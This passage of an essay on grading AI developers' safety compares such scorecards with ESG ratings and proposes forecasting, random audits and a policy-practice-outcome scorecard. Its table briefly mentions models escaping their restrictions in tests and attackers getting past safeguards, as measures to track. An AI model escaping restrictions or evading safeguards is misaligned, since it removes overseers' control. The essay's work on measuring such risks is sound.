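Suppose three developers each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next decade, and a more careful fourth company, with a 1% chance, enters the market. Because these probabilities are small, adding them gives roughly the total risk.

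| How the three rivals respond | Newcomer's own risk (percentage points) | Change in rivals' risk | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| They carry on as before | +1.0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| They rush, and each one's risk rises to 2.5% | +1.0 | +1.5 | +2.5 |
| They copy its safeguards, and each one's risk falls to 1.5% | +1.0 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| One of them gives up | +1.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

The newcomer would deserve the industry's best grade in all four cases, but in two of them the world would be safer without it. Supporters of safety-minded developers say these companies have to compete at the frontier to study the strongest models and to influence rules and rivals. Critics reply that competition forces them to chase profits like everyone else. Grading a company's own conduct can't show which side is right.

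There is evidence that developers can both raise and lower each other's safety standards. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer commits to a safety measure, its rivals can't as easily claim that it is impractical. But they also found that several developers judge their own risk against what competitors have already released, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest one before it, the permitted risk can more than double in eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1), even though each increase is small.

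Calls for a pause had the same weakness. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a slowdown within days of each other in 2026, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support one. Each made it conditional on other leading companies verifiably stopping at the same time. Anthropic and OpenAI have since slowed some of their training anyway, so competition doesn't rule out all restraint. Still, Axios described the institute's report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

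ESG ratings show that a company can score well without having a good effect on the world, and this applies even more to AI developers. The usual remedy, measuring a company's own emissions more accurately, doesn't work for them because their most important effects may be on what other companies do. Raters can still grade some of the conduct that influences rivals, such as lobbying, sharing safety research and making pledges that don't depend on what competitors do. They should also state clearly that a company's grade doesn't show its net effect.

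### Few developers

ESG researchers could study hundreds or thousands of companies at once. A correlation of 0.3 between AI safety grades and later harm would be worth knowing about, but a researcher would need about 85 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With nine developers, the correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant.

Even 30 companies are too few to measure precisely how much two raters agree. *Navigating Uncertainty in ESG Investing* (2023) compared four ESG raters on the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index and found that the highest correlation between any two raters was 0.504. If those companies were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation would run from about 0.18 to 0.73, or from slight to strong agreement.

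Researchers could get more data by treating each model as a separate case. But models from the same developer share staff, data and procedures, so ten models from one developer provide much less evidence than one model from each of ten developers.

The small number of AI developers also makes it easier to study each one in depth. KLD could not have sent inspectors into all 3,000 companies it covered, but a well-funded team could spend a month a year at each of nine AI developers. SaferAI wrote more than 100,000 words explaining its scores for 12 frameworks, which no ESG rater could do for a whole stock market. The statistical methods that exposed the problems with ESG ratings mostly can't be applied to AI developers, so raters will have to rely on close study of each company instead.

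### Raters with aims of their own

The nonprofits and universities behind most AI scorecards don't face the commercial temptations that Refinitiv and Moody's did, but those that campaign for regulation get more attention for a report full of failing grades, and they may sincerely regard agreement with their policies as a sign of responsibility. Readers can easily spot and ignore a political indicator such as FLI's on prohibiting superintelligence, unlike the bias from a hidden commercial tie.

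Commercial conflicts of interest could still arise. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI developers, but they warn about auditors being paid by the companies they audit. They cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, giving Andersen good reason to keep Enron happy. An auditor of AI developers would have even fewer clients to choose from. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also recommend finding ways to pay auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited.

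The findings about investor-driven bias in ESG ratings don't apply to the current nonprofit AI safety scorecards, but it is still worth asking who benefits from a rating. That question will matter more if investors, insurers or the developers themselves begin to pay for the scorecards.

### Using ESG methods on AI directly

Some investors already assess AI with ESG tools. Lee and colleagues, from Australia's national science agency and the fund manager Alphinity, released their three-part ESG-AI framework in April 2024. The first part assesses how much 27 uses of AI in nine industries, such as credit scoring in banking, could affect society and the environment. The second contains ten governance indicators, and the third contains 42 detailed questions.

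The ten indicators have equal weight. A company gets a "High" governance level if it meets eight or more and a "Low" one if it meets three or fewer. The indicators include whether the board is responsible for AI, whether at least one director has strong technology experience and whether the company has a public AI policy. None measures what the company's AI did. A company meets the indicator on incidents by tracking and reporting them internally, so one with 50 serious incidents would meet it if it had tracked and reported them all.

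The detailed questions have a more familiar problem, which is that Lee and colleagues score each answer by how much the company discloses, from 0 for no evidence to 5 for comprehensive disclosure. An average of 4.5 or more counts as "Strong". A bank that fully documented a badly flawed system for checking its credit model could score 5, while a bank that kept an excellent system to itself would score 0.

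The framework is more defensible as a guide to conversations than as a rating. It is meant for investors who meet companies in person and can ask about unpublished policies, and it leaves the final level to their judgement. It also suggests metrics such as energy use and accuracy but doesn't turn them into points. Its picture of how banks and miners use AI is realistic because it comes from interviews with 28 companies.

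Perera and colleagues were not trying to measure catastrophic risk, and their framework would measure it poorly. Almost any leading AI developer has a director who understands technology, and it could reach the "High" level without ever testing whether its models help people make weapons. They also list a strong ESG record among the factors that give investors confidence in a company's AI. An investor who follows that advice risks a rater effect, in which the company's ESG record biases their view of its AI.

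A conventional ESG rating that measures financial risk would miss most of the danger from an AI developer, because shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Even a perfectly accurate rating of the risk to shareholders would capture only a two-hundredth of the expected harm. Investors also expect other people to bear most of the cost of carbon emissions, but that damage arrives gradually and governments can tax emissions along the way.

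### How to test a scorecard

Agreement between graders is the easiest thing to test. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven criteria, each graded from A to F. Two panels could use it to grade the same frameworks without seeing each other's grades. If each reviewer graded only one criterion, a reviewer's fondness for a company could not affect the grades on the other criteria.

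Agreement among raters wouldn't show that their grades mean anything, so raters could also make forecasts. When FLI publishes a new edition, it could register predictions about each developer for the following year. It could predict whether the company will publish its safety tests on the day it releases its next model, whether outside testers will break the model's safeguards for under $1,000, and whether the company will weaken its framework.

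A standard way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose the rater gives developer A a 90% chance of publishing on time and developer B a 40% chance, and only A does.

Rater's score = (0.1² + 0.4²) ÷ 2 = 0.085

A forecaster who knew only that 70% of past reports had been on time would have given both developers 70%, for a score of (0.3² + 0.7²) ÷ 2 = 0.29. Two forecasts are too few to prove anything, but asking 20 questions about each of nine developers would give 180 a year. The fairest comparison is with a forecast based on each company's own record, because past pollution predicted later pollution much better than KLD's ratings did. Organisers could also show the grades to a random half of a group of forecasters and see whether that half forecasts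 more accurately.

Forecasts can cover only events that outsiders can see, so an auditor with inside access has to check the rest. The auditor could check 30 of a developer's safety claims, drawn at random, without telling the company in advance which ones. If 10% of the company's claims were false, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If all 30 held up, the auditor could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the company's claims were false (3 ÷ 30, by the same rule as for catastrophes). Thirty claims are enough to test whether one claim in ten is false, whereas 45 developer-years are too few to test whether one year in a thousand ends in disaster.

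This assumes that the auditor can recognise a false claim. Brundage and colleagues caution that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud, and that many developers' claims are too vague to verify. They propose that auditors also check companies against outside standards, so that a developer can't pass by claiming almost nothing, and that findings lapse when a company changes the audited system. Their proposal has four levels of assurance, and the top two, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception, are not yet feasible.

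Finally, raters could stop combining different kinds of evidence. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki compared European companies' disclosure with their emissions, which is possible only when the two are separate. Their results changed with the choice of disclosure rating, so raters would also need to publish the underlying data. A scorecard of AI developers might look like this:

| Topic | Policy | Practice | Outcome |
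|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of public models | Does the framework say when the company will withhold a model? | Did it run the promised tests before its last release? | What does it cost an attacker to get past the safeguards? |
| Whistleblowing | Does the policy protect staff who go to a regulator? | Do staff know about it and use it? | What happened to the people who spoke up? |
| Loss of control | Does the framework set a limit on risky abilities? | Can the company shut down a misbehaving model quickly? | How often do models escape their restrictions in tests? |

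Researchers could then check whether a developer's policy score predicts its practice a year later, and whether practice predicts outcomes. Raters might disagree more about the last column than the first, as ESG raters did, but they could reduce this by publishing their cut-offs before they see the results. The last cell would still hold only a warning sign, and a rater should label it as that, not as a measure of catastrophic risk.
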